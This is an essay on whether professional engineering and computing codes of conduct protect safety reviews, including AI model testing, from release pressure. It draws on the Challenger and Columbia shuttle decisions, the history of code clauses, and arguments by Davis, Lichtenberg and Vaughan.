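# Do professional codes of conduct protect safety reviews from release pressure?

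## What safety codes say and how release pressure weakens a review

A professional code of conduct is a written statement of the duties a profession sets for its members, whoever employs them. Engineers in the United States have had such codes since the early twentieth century, and computing professionals wrote theirs later. Most of these codes now put public safety ahead of the employer's interests. Several groups want a similar code for the people who build and test artificial intelligence (AI). They hope a written duty will help staff keep to a safety standard when their employer wants to release a product.

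Suppose a tester at an AI company has run thirty of the ninety tests they planned for a new model and has found nothing alarming. The launch is on Friday, a rival has just released a competing product, and the manager asks the tester to sign the approval form today.

*Software Engineering Code of Ethics* (Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson, 1997) presents a draft code for two computing societies, under which engineers would approve software only with "a well-founded belief that it is safe" and only once it "has passed appropriate tests". On a plain reading, the tester should not sign. But the manager can reply that the thirty tests were the appropriate ones, and the same draft lists completing the work "on time and at reasonable cost" among the engineer's duties. Another clause forbids engineers to put an employer's interest ahead of the public's, but it does not specify how many tests are enough.

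A safety review is the set of tests and judgements that a company must finish before it releases a product or before an operation goes ahead. Safety staff are the employees whose job is to test, review or approve the product. Release pressure means the deadlines, competition and management demands that make it hard to delay a release for safety. The tester in the example is under considerable pressure even though nobody has threatened them. How people respond depends partly on safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how an organisation treats danger in daily work. Researchers call an organisation high-reliability if it runs a hazardous operation for long periods with very few serious accidents, as air traffic control does.

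### Five ways to weaken a review

Managers can weaken a review most directly by cutting its time. If a six-week review is cut to two weeks but all ninety tests stay on the plan, the testers run whatever finishes fastest and miss the faults that appear only in long use. Managers can also narrow the scope, for instance by postponing the tests with live internet access to the next version. The review then finishes on schedule, and its report is accurate about what it covers but omits any faults those tests would have found.

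A waiver is written permission to skip or fail one requirement on one occasion. A single waiver may be sensible, but when each one is used to justify the next, people come to accept a known departure from the standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process. A company can go further and change the threshold itself. If the limit was one dangerous answer in a thousand and the model gives three, the company can raise the limit to five so that the model passes. All of these can contribute to erosion, the gradual loosening of a safety standard in practice, whether or not its written text changes.

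The fifth way release pressure weakens a review is by reversing the burden of proof. Normally, the people who want to release a product have to show that it is safe. Under pressure, those who want to delay may instead have to prove that it is dangerous. The other four ways do the most damage when this happens, because a tester who still has sixty tests to run has little evidence that the product is either safe or dangerous.

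*Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1986) begins with a case of release pressure from the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986. Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. His engineers had unanimously recommended against launching because the rubber rings that sealed the boosters seemed to lose their resilience in the cold. They had almost no test data below 40°F and had to extrapolate. The Space Center's practice was to launch only with the technical staff's approval, but its officials were "appalled" by the evidence for a delay and pressed Thiokol to reconsider. Lund repeated the objections. Then his boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and Lund approved the launch. All seven astronauts died. The approval rule was in force throughout,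 but the lack of test data was treated as a weakness in the engineers' objection when it should have been a reason not to launch.

Industries in which an accident could be disastrous try to set the burden of proof in advance. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points to aviation and nuclear power, where operators must rigorously demonstrate safety before they start, and argues that AI researchers should scrutinise every safety claim "as though it were false". By that standard, the tester's thirty clean results would be a reason to keep testing.

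### Codes, frameworks, oaths and licences

Several kinds of document might be relevant to the tester's decision. People often call them all "codes", which makes it easy to miss large differences in who backs them.

| | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code | A professional society | Members, whoever employs them | The society | Advice or censure; at worst, loss of membership |
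| Company code | The employer | Its own staff | The employer | Discipline or dismissal |
| Company safety framework | An AI developer | The company itself | The developer | Public criticism; legal consequences where a statute demands compliance |
| Oath | A society or any other group | The person who takes it | The group, for later takers | A bad conscience and a worse reputation |
| Licence | The state, usually through a board | The licence holder | Lawmakers or the board | Loss of the right to practise |

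The fourth column matters most to a reviewer under pressure. A company code is a set of conduct rules that an employer writes for its own staff and can amend. A company safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on the tests and safeguards required before training or release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by the AI-testing organisation METR, compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. If an employee appeals to a threshold in such a framework, the company may lawfully change it before the next launch. California's Senate Bill 53 limits this freedom somewhat by obliging large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though the developer still writes the text.

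Oaths are shorter and more personal than codes of conduct. In June 1954, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adopted the Engineers' Creed, a pledge to place the public welfare "above all other considerations". Nobody can revise the creed to suit a launch date, but it contains nothing about tests.

### The clauses that bear on a reviewer

Of the main codes, NSPE's offers the most to someone overruled by a manager. Its July 2019 revision requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". An engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers may not sign plans that fall short of the applicable engineering standards, and if the employer insists, they must tell the proper authorities and "withdraw from further service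 on the project". This duty is strong, but after the engineer withdraws, the project can continue with someone more willing. The clause on signatures also assumes a standard set outside the company, so it gives less help to a tester whose only standard is the company's own test plan.

The Association for Computing Machinery's present code, adopted in June 2018, calls the public good "the paramount consideration" and tells members to "resist inducements" to neglect the harm that poor work can do (ACM, 2018). Its clause on evaluation is the most relevant to testers. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the system needs "frequent reassessment of risk" or "it should not be deployed". Members must report signs of danger, and if leaders do nothing, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", though the code warns that careless reports can also do harm. Members may break their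 employer's policies only for a compelling ethical reason, and they must accept responsibility if they do, so they bear the risk of having judged wrongly.

IEEE, a large society for electrical and electronics engineers, has a much shorter code. Members agree to hold public safety paramount and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". They also promise "to not retaliate against individuals reporting a violation". Retaliation means punishing an employee, through dismissal, pay, rank or assignments, for raising or acting on a safety concern. This promise is useful if the tester's manager belongs to IEEE, but it places no duty on the company.

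In January 2019, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted ACM's code as the expression of "the conscience of the AI profession", changing "computing professional" to "AI professional" nearly throughout. The clause on evaluation is the same, including the phrase about deployment.

Davis (1998), in *Engineering and ethics*, observed that many disputes concern the interpretation of "public", "safety" and "paramount". None of the four societies attaches a number of tests, a minimum period or a level of acceptable risk to its clause. A society could hardly do so for every product its members make, but without such specifics, a member and a manager who disagree can both invoke the code in good faith.

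### How public safety became "paramount"

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) rejected a rule for overruled engineers before it had a code of conduct. Hoke (2007) recounts that in 1877 the society's secretary, Gabriel Leverich, proposed a resolution declaring it unprofessional for engineers to keep working after their employers overruled them on serious risks to life and property. The board thought the idea unnecessary and faintly insulting, since it believed no respectable engineer would let business override the public welfare. It resolved instead that it would be "inexpedient" for the society to tell members their duties in private practice.

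The electrical engineers' code of 1912, which Luegenbiehl and Davis reprint, made "the protection of a client's or employer's interests his first professional obligation". Critics complained almost at once that the early codes focused on employers and fellow engineers and offered the public little beyond education. Luegenbiehl and Davis both gave this usual account, but Davis later objected to it. *Three myths about codes of engineering ethics* (Davis, 2001) lists among the myths the belief that the earliest codes ranked loyalty to the employer above the public interest.

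The 1912 text partly supports both readings. Engineers had to make every effort to remedy dangerous defects and to bring them to the employer's attention. They also had to leave enterprises of questionable character. Those who ran a job were not to let "non-technical persons" overrule them on purely engineering questions, a rule that might help a reviewer today. However, engineers had to report danger only to the client or employer, and the code discouraged technical discussion in the public press. An engineer whose employer ignored a warning could resign, but the code included no instruction to tell anyone else.

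ASCE finally adopted a code in 1914, mainly to keep up with medicine and law, according to Hoke. Its six rules all concerned clients and other engineers, and none mentioned the public. One made it unprofessional to review another engineer's work for the same client without that engineer's knowledge or consent, unless the engineer had left the job. In 1924 the American Association of Engineers told its members to regard "duty to the public welfare as paramount to all other obligations", which is close to the modern wording, but that association had little influence. In 1947 eight major engineering organisations adopted or assented to a common code, but several gradually returned to their own. ASCE took up the duty to "hold paramount" public safety only in 1976, ninety-nine years after Leverich's resolution.

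Even then, not every code adopted the word "paramount". In the code it approved, IEEE (2013) asked members to accept responsibility for "decisions consistent with the safety, health, and welfare of the public". This wording is weaker because a decision can be consistent with safety without putting it first. The current IEEE code uses "paramount".

### What happens after a breach

Breaking a professional code usually brings no formal penalty. Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote that professional societies generally did not enforce their codes, and that an engineer who broke one was unlikely to face even formal censure. The likely penalty was the bad opinion of those who knew. The written rules allow heavier sanctions. AAAI can suspend or expel a member, and IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee* describes outcomes that run from education to loss of membership. But few cases reach investigation at ACM.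 In the years after the 2018 revision of its code, its ethics committee received about five to ten complaints a year, and only two to five fell within its scope with enough evidence to investigate. ACM also applies the procedure only to members, so it does not cover a tester who never joined. Wolf (2024), in *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, records that the committee was exploring how to apply the code to non-members.

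A society could also use its code to defend members against their employers, and IEEE once did. In 1972 three engineers at the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in San Francisco reported safety problems in the automatic train control, first to their supervisor and then to upper management, and lost their jobs. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, the society filed a brief in their lawsuit in 1975, arguing that engineers have an implied contract to practise ethically and that dismissing them for doing so violates public policy. The case ended in a settlement. IEEE set up a committee in 1978 to discipline members and to support those whose jobs were at risk, and added a hotline in the 1990s. It stopped all such support in 1998. Walter Elden, who wrote the article, belongs to a group campaigning to restore that support, so he is not a neutral source, but IEEE's current rules are consistent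 with his account. Its reporting line now takes complaints only about IEEE's own activities and refuses reports about any other organisation, "including the employers of members", so our tester could not use it to report the Friday launch.

Licensing gives a code more force because a state can take away a licence and with it the right to practise. NSPE's code is potentially enforceable in this way, but only against registered engineers. Luegenbiehl and Davis noted in the 1980s that most engineers in the United States held no licence. Some people now propose licences for AI engineers.

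No published code appears to be written specifically for AI safety staff. The nearest adopted one is AAAI's, which covers everyone who works on AI and has no separate part for people who test or approve models. Navaie has proposed an "Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment" with eight principles and a scoring system, but it governs how researchers document and check their claims, and no body has yet made it a condition of membership or employment. The frameworks that METR compared are commitments by companies. A smaller society or a company's internal handbook may well contain something closer, though a handbook would be a company code, which the employer could change.

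People disagree about whether a written code would help the tester. Some argue that a code shared by all the staff lets them refuse together, whereas one person refusing alone would be easy to replace. Others answer that standards erode in small steps that each look reasonable at the time, so nobody knowingly breaks a rule and nobody invokes the code. A more sceptical group holds that reviews survive only where reviewers are protected from retaliation and have stop authority, meaning a formal right to halt work or a release even if the managers responsible for the schedule object, with no power for those managers to override the decision.

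## The view that a shared code lets staff refuse together

The best-known argument that a shared code lets staff refuse together comes from Michael Davis, who built it around the night before the Challenger launch. He first wrote it for a teaching module with Heinz Luegenbiehl. In *Learning to Teach Engineering Ethics*, Davis (2024) recalls that he took over the draft in 1986 because Luegenbiehl had writer's block, and that he threw out most of it except some rules of thumb for working through a case, so the argument is largely his own. When the publisher lost interest in the module, Davis turned its first half into an article, which came out in 1991 and became common reading in engineering ethics. In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, he argues that a code is "central to advising individual engineers how to conduct themselves" and to judging what they did.

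### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall as low as 18°F overnight. At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, Robert Ebeling gathered the engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah, and they agreed that this was far below any temperature they had qualified the boosters for. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's liaison at the Kennedy Space Center. McDonald told him to bring in Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, and said he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes McDonald's testimony.

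Roger Boisjoly, one of the two Thiokol engineers who argued hardest against the launch, writes in *Telecon Meeting* that the engineers had less than an hour to prepare fourteen charts for the evening call with NASA. Each booster joint had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. Cold hardens the rubber, and Boisjoly compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too slowly, hot gas could get past it. Within about a third of a second of ignition, the metal parts would have moved so far apart that the second ring probably could not seal either.

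Boisjoly's main evidence came from the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F. Gas had leaked past the first ring and blackened the grease behind it. The forecast implied that Challenger's rings would be at 27 to 29°F. When people on the call asked him to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he could not because he lacked the data, which he had been trying to get since October, but he knew the conditions were "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. He replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, but by then NASA had flown for years with damaged rings.

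Lund presented the engineers' conclusion against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for boosters, for his recommendation. Kilminster declined to go against his engineers. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was appalled by the recommendation but said he would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at that point the refusal still stood.

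At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, began by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them, and Boisjoly put photographs of the soot in front of them. Both men gave up when they saw nobody was listening. About ten engineers were in the room. Boisjoly testified that none of them spoke in favour of launching, but he remembered only Thompson and himself continuing to speak against it. Mason asked the other managers in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and nobody answered. He then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

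Four executives, including Lund, made Thiokol's final decision, and the engineers had no vote. Kilminster rejoined the call and read out a handwritten list of reasons to launch, which NASA accepted without further questions. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought these officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

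NASA had several reasons to want a launch that morning. According to Davis's account, reprinted in the open textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, the shuttle programme was falling behind schedule and Congress was complaining. A launch would also have let the president announce the first teacher in space in his State of the Union address the following evening.

### Why a replacement should refuse too

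Luegenbiehl and Davis asked what it means to think like an engineer if Mason, an engineer himself, could ask Lund to stop doing it. It must involve more than technical knowledge, because Mason had just used his own to re-examine the evidence. They concluded that it also means keeping to the standards engineers expect of one another, which are written down in a code.

The argument begins with engineers who have no shared code. They may still refuse a job they think too dangerous, but only as private individuals, and the employer can find someone with fewer scruples. The employer may even be right to treat their qualms as "a disability much like a tendency to make errors". They have a strong incentive to keep quiet, because if they speak up, they may lose their jobs without stopping the work.

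If engineers generally accept a rule that public safety comes first, an employer can still dismiss one who refuses to break it, but the replacement has the same duty and should refuse for the same reason. Luegenbiehl and Davis therefore describe a code as a "contract between professionals". It protects each member from pressure to cut corners by making it reasonably likely that most other members will not take advantage of that member's good conduct. They accept that a law could also do this.

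Every engineer benefits when other engineers follow the rule. They are safer as members of the public, and at work they less often have to choose between conscience and career. The last step of the argument is that Lund cannot fairly defend his change of mind. He could have appealed only to Thiokol's interests or his own, and a code exists largely to stop engineers from acting on those interests at the public's expense. If he let other engineers use the same defence, he would help destroy a practice that benefits him.

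It also doesn't matter whether Lund joined a society or promised to follow its code. Luegenbiehl and Davis compare the duty to the legal obligation of someone who has accepted a benefit, regardless of what they signed. Davis later gave the profession's answer to an engineer who says they made no promise: "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer."

This reasoning shows that an exception would be unfair, but it could still benefit the engineer who makes it. An engineer who signs while everyone else refuses keeps the job and still benefits from the others' restraint. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that Lund could ignore engineering ethics, but warn that colleagues might then refuse to work with him and the government might bar him from projects it funds. Both penalties depend on other people finding out what he did and caring about it.

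It is also unclear whether Lund made an exception of himself. When the commission asked why he had changed his mind, he said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, and that the roles had switched that evening without his noticing. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. He did not mention his job or the contract. He was speaking a month after the accident and had an obvious interest in describing an honest mistake. But Boisjoly, who had no reason to protect him, also complained that NASA had made the engineers prove the launch was unsafe. Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge that they only assumed Lund had weighed the matter as a manager would.

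If Lund's account is right, he needed help recognising what was happening more than he needed a reason to resist temptation. Lichtenberg (1996) argues in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?* that codes can provide this help. People often do wrong because they have never properly described to themselves what they are doing, and an explicit rule makes an uncomfortable description harder to avoid. "Making a management decision" sounds acceptable in a way that "approving a launch without evidence that it is safe" does not. A clause placing the burden of proof on those who want to launch might have drawn Lund's attention to the difference, although Boisjoly believed that NASA's own rules already placed the burden there and should have stopped the launch.

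### The condition that people already follow the code

Davis's argument depends on engineers generally acting as their code requires, "whether or not they know it exists". Luegenbiehl and Davis write that if engineers do not, the code is a dead letter, like the rules of a cooperative game that nobody is playing. Lund would then have had no professional reason to obey it and would have had to rely on his private judgement. A professional society therefore cannot create the duty just by publishing a code.

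They thought engineering met the condition, and their evidence was that Lund's engineers had put the astronauts' safety first. This is fairly weak evidence. Engineers who had seen the blackened grease might have objected out of ordinary decency, and we can infer little about a whole profession from a single recommendation at one company.

Davis later collected better evidence, partly because he had begun to doubt that teaching engineering ethics was good for students. If engineers could only obey or lose their jobs, the course might harm the students who took it seriously. He and his colleague Vivian Weil first surveyed nearly a hundred former students. Almost 90% replied, and a few described arguments from the course that had changed a manager's mind, but Weil lost the study before anyone published it. By 1990 they had also interviewed about thirty engineers and thirty managers. Davis reports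 that at every company they visited, the engineers seemed to have the final word on safety.

The interviews suggest that the practice was real at those companies, at least on ordinary working days. However, the interviewees were describing their own workplaces, and the study covered ten firms in and around Chicago, as Byrne (2000) notes in *Thinking Like an Engineer*, a review of Davis's 1998 book of the same name. Byrne also notes that the engineers stressed safety and quality but were not conscious of their codes. This is compatible with Davis's condition, which requires only that people behave as the code says. But the engineers may have learned to behave this way from training and colleagues, so a written code for AI testers might not produce the same behavior. Experiments can test more directly whether reading a code changes what people do.

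### How many people have to refuse

A shared code protects a review reliably only if each reviewer is very likely to refuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a manager has time to ask three reviewers to approve a release before the deadline and needs only one signature. Each reviewer refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others. The review holds only if all three refuse, which has probability *q*³. That is about 73% if *q* is 0.9, but only 12.5% if *q* is 0.5.

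A code that persuades only some of the staff therefore achieves little. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the review's chances by nine percentage points, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 1 improves them by twenty-seven. Large teams are also more vulnerable if anyone in them can sign. With ten reviewers who each refuse 90% of the time, the review holds only 35% of the time. Lichtenberg suggests that a code usually works once compliance passes some threshold. This is plausible for her example of professionals who agree not to advertise in certain ways, because a few defectors would do limited damage, but a single defector is enough to release a product.

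In practice, reviewers are unlikely to decide independently. Lichtenberg gives two reasons why one person's compliance can encourage another's. Acting with others is usually less demanding for each person than acting alone, and each person's action is more likely to achieve something. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues have refused is harder to single out for punishment and can see that their own refusal may decide the outcome. Suppose the first of three reviewers refuses with probability 0.5, but each later one, on hearing of the earlier refusals, refuses with probability 0.9. All three then refuse, and the review holds, about 40% of the time, more than three times as often as when they decide independently at 0.5.

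Influence can also work in the manager's favour. If the first reviewer refuses and loses a good assignment, the others may take this as a warning. If their probability of refusing fell to 0.3, the review would hold less than 5% of the time. A manager can also speak to each reviewer separately without mentioning that anyone else has refused. A published code is most useful then, because reviewers who cannot talk to one another can still reasonably guess what their colleagues will do. That guess is only as reliable as the colleagues' record of following the code, which is why Davis's condition matters.

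The illustration also assumes that the manager must ask the reviewers. At Thiokol, none of the ten or so engineers supported the launch, but Mason bypassed their joint refusal by leaving the decision to four executives. Boisjoly testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's view and then decide, though he later called the executives' private discussion unethical. If even the firmest objectors regard their refusal as advice, a manager can overrule all of them without replacing anyone.

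### Objections to Davis's account

The philosopher John Ladd rejected codes of professional ethics altogether in 1980. He argued that ethics requires people to judge for themselves, so an association cannot dictate it to its members. Lichtenberg quotes his claim that imposing principles on people and calling them ethics "contradicts the notion of ethics itself". She replies that if the word is the problem, we can call the document a code of conduct and lose nothing important. Laws against murder also limit people's autonomy, and we accept them because we care more about preventing murder than about the motives of those who refrain. She adds that a code creates only a presumption in favour of obeying, which members can override after reflection, ideally by disagreeing openly.

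Davis answers that "ethics" can also mean the special standards that apply to people because they belong to a group, and an association can clearly help set those. These replies seem sufficient for safety reviews. A reviewer who refuses only because the code says so delays a release just as effectively as one who refuses out of conviction. Ladd's concern is stronger when the code does not cover a problem, because reviewers used to looking up answers may have had little practice working them out.

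Codes are often unclear even to people who want to follow them. The astronauts worked for Thiokol's client, so Lund could have wondered whether they counted as "the public". Luegenbiehl and Davis considered several readings of the term. If it means everyone, the duty is too weak, since few dangers threaten everyone equally. If it means anyone at all, engineers could hardly build a tunnel or a chemical plant, because each puts somebody at some risk. They settled on people who are vulnerable because they lack the information, technical knowledge or time to protect themselves. The astronauts had been told about the ice on the boosters and could have refused to fly, so they were not part of the public with respect to the ice. But they were part of the public with respect to the O-rings, because they did not know about them. Lund therefore had to refuse approval or insist that someone brief the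 crew and let them decide.

"Paramount" is easier to interpret. IEEE's 1979 code, which did not use the word, made members' duties to employers subject to the rest of the code but put no such limit on the duty to protect the public, so safety took priority when the two conflicted. But the disagreement at Thiokol was mainly about how much evidence of danger should stop a launch, and neither interpretation settles that. NSPE's code defined safety partly by accepted engineering standards, and none existed for such a new use of O-rings. Lund also had only half an hour, while Luegenbiehl and Davis needed several pages to reach their answer about the astronauts.

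More specific wording would help. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that NSPE's 1954 code told engineers to guard against conditions in their work that were "dangerous or threatening to life, limb or property", which plainly covered the crew. Lichtenberg describes a similar improvement in medicine. The American Medical Association once condemned "sexual misconduct" without defining it, so doctors could assume that their own behaviour did not qualify. A later version specified that sexual contact during the doctor–patient relationship was misconduct. A code for AI testers could likewise list the tests required before anyone may approve a model, but its writers would have to update the list as models changed.

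Lund's two roles raise a different problem. A profile by the news agency UPI, *Robert Lund* (1986), counted him among the four company officials who overruled the engineers, but a company can reasonably expect a vice-president to think about contracts and schedules. Davis recalls that the philosopher Richard De George went further, arguing that engineers should do what their managers tell them and that they seldom know enough about the context to see an ethical issue anyway. The Thiokol engineers, however, understood the danger better than anyone else on the call.

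Luegenbiehl and Davis thought that Lund should have told Mason that a company wanting a vice-president who thinks like a manager "should not have hired an engineer". On their view, engineering ethics applies whenever people use their engineering knowledge or a power they hold partly because they are engineers. Lund's approval carried weight because he was head of engineering, so the code applied to him even when he acted as a manager. But a company can avoid this by giving the final decision to someone with no engineering role. An AI company might, for instance, let a product manager approve a model after hearing from the testers, and a code for testers would not bind the product manager.

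Byrne thinks Davis's approach has a basic flaw, because Davis treats a code as essential to a profession yet gives as much attention to how little codes achieve, and admits that the societies generally do not enforce them. Davis's argument partly withstands this objection because it relies on a shared practice, which can survive without formal penalties if colleagues expect it of one another. But such a practice is most likely to fail under heavy pressure, when people most need it, and by Davis's reasoning the professional duty disappears once the practice has broken down. The argument therefore gives engineers a good reason to maintain a practice they already have, but it helps AI testers much less, because they would have to start one and the first to refuse cannot count on anyone else doing the same.

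Byrne also objects that Davis neglects moral duties that exist apart from any code and gives managers' preferences too much weight. Engineers could then use the limits of their code as an excuse not to take concerns outside the company, for example by blowing the whistle. On the first point, Luegenbiehl and Davis say that people have responsibilities beyond their profession and that showing that they followed its rules does not free them from blame. The second objection is harder to dismiss, since Byrne reports that Davis advised employers to use informal channels so that nobody would have to blow the whistle. The Thiokol engineers had informal channels, and these failed within half an hour.

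Davis recognised that a code leaves engineers exposed, and wrote that they need "a systematic way to protect members of their profession" who act ethically against an employer's wishes. Byrne remarks that some readers might take this as a call for a union, but that Davis proposes nothing beyond a profession with an adequate code. Engineers who refuse must therefore hope that their employer will defer to their judgement or, if not, that their colleagues will support them.

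## The view that standards erode without anyone breaking a rule

Davis's argument concerns engineers who can see that a manager wants them to approve something unsafe. Diane Vaughan, who coined the term "normalisation of deviance", thought that the people who kept approving shuttle launches before 1986 mostly could not see that they were approving something unsafe. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she drew on original NASA documents, the Rogers Commission's interviews and her own, and concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". The commission had judged the managers more harshly. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project for NASA, the commission held that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. If Vaughan is right, a duty to refuse unsafe work would have changed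 little, because the people bound by it would have believed they were complying.

### How damage to the O-rings became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, so under the original design any damage meant that something had gone wrong. The first warning came in 1977, before any shuttle had flown, when the joint opened during a pressure test that should have closed it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos of protest, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol's engineers did not think the opening would cause serious trouble.

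In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas cut 0.053 inches into the first of the two rings sealing a joint. The review before the next flight did not discuss it. A year later Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup once pressure had opened the joint, and it reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Programme rules required such systems to survive one failure, so NASA needed a waiver. Headquarters approved it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

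The decisive step came after the flight of February 1984, which damaged two rings. Thiokol calculated that gas could cut at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. The word "acceptable" first appeared at a review on 8 March 1984. The margin was 0.005 inches, but any damage up to 0.090 inches now counted as predicted behavior for the joint. This was the baseline for the next flight, in April.

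The Rogers Commission examined the papers of the Flight Readiness Reviews, the chain of meetings that passed information from the contractor through Marshall to headquarters before each launch. The papers show how the official description changed.

| Flight | Launch | Deepest cut in a first ring (inches) | How the reviews that followed described the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 0.053 | No mention |
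| 41-B | February 1984 | 0.040 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 0.046, with the first soot behind a ring | "Allowable" |
| 51-C | January 1985 | 0.038, with gas past the first ring in four joints | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D | April 1985 | 0.068 | No mention |
| 51-B | April 1985 | 0.171, with the second ring also cut | "Closed" |
| 51-I | August 1985 | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-B | November 1985 | 0.039, with gas past one ring | "Within experience base", then "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

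The larger cuts of 1985 were all in the nozzle joints. In the joints between the booster's segments, one of which failed and destroyed Challenger, no recovered booster had a deeper cut than the one from 1981. The official description of the damage therefore became less strict even where the cuts were not steadily getting deeper.

Flight 51-B should have ended this reasoning. When Thiokol took the nozzle joint apart in June 1985, the cut in the first ring was nearly twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the first ring would seal, and this one never had. Engineers blamed the leak test, in which technicians pumped air between the rings before launch. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty in the joint could hide a ring that was not sealing, so the engineers raised the pressure to 200. The higher pressure fixed the test but made another problem worse, because the air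 blew holes in the putty and jets of hot gas came through them. Damage or leakage at the nozzle joints had affected 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50, 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Thiokol and NASA both knew that the holes could harm the rings.

After the June discovery, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which on paper barred flights until someone had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last flight. Mulloy told the commission that the constraint obliged him to show whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", but each newly damaged ring expanded that base. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although the company was still looking for a solution. Asked why he had drafted the request, Brian Russell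 of Thiokol answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The system marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, in an entry that Mulloy called an error.

### Why a duty to refuse does little here

A reviewer of the shuttle's boosters in March 1984 could have met most of the clauses in today's codes. The draft software code of 1997 requires "a well-founded belief" that a product is safe, and the reviewer could have based that belief on a calculation, a laboratory test and ten flights that had returned. ACM's code requires frequent reassessment of risk, and NASA reassessed the boosters before every launch. A House committee that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that the readiness reviews had worked as designed, but could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that managers had already accepted.

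The tester in the opening example could end up in the same position. Suppose the company releases the model after thirty of the ninety tests and nothing goes wrong. For the next version, thirty is the usual number, and a colleague who asks for ninety seems to be asking for something extra. A newly hired tester could run the thirty and sign the form without breaking a clause that requires "appropriate tests".

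A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. NASA had flown 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a one-in-thirty chance of disaster, a run that long would still have happened about 44% of the time, so NASA could not tell from its record whether the shuttle was fairly safe or very dangerous.

Some people at NASA did break rules, though. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, who apparently never learned of this one. Unlike other anomalies, the 1981 damage did not get a tracking number. Reviewers also kept treating the second ring as a backup for years after NASA officially ruled that it was not one. A code's duty to disclose dangers promptly covers failures like these quite well, and an engineer who took that duty seriously might have told headquarters about the constraint.

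### Foam on Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle in much the same way. Its written requirements for the external fuel tank stated that "no debris shall emanate" from the critical zone, apart from minor wear caused by heat. Yet after Columbia's first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-shield tiles because of debris damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened next at one spot, a wedge of insulating foam where the shuttle was attached to the tank.

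In June 1983, a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off during a space shuttle launch. NASA logged an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the entry once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the review documents included nothing about correcting the foam loss. A larger piece came off in June 1992 and caused the worst tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed that case as an "accepted flight risk", while another decided it was not a safety issue.

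On 7 October 2002 foam from the same place hit a booster. Managers had logged an anomaly after every earlier loss they knew of, but this time they declined to. The next flight was due in November, yet they gave the tank project until 5 December to find the cause, and later moved the deadline until after Columbia's return. A delay would have upset the schedule for the International Space Station. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and foam struck its wing 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle broke up on re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

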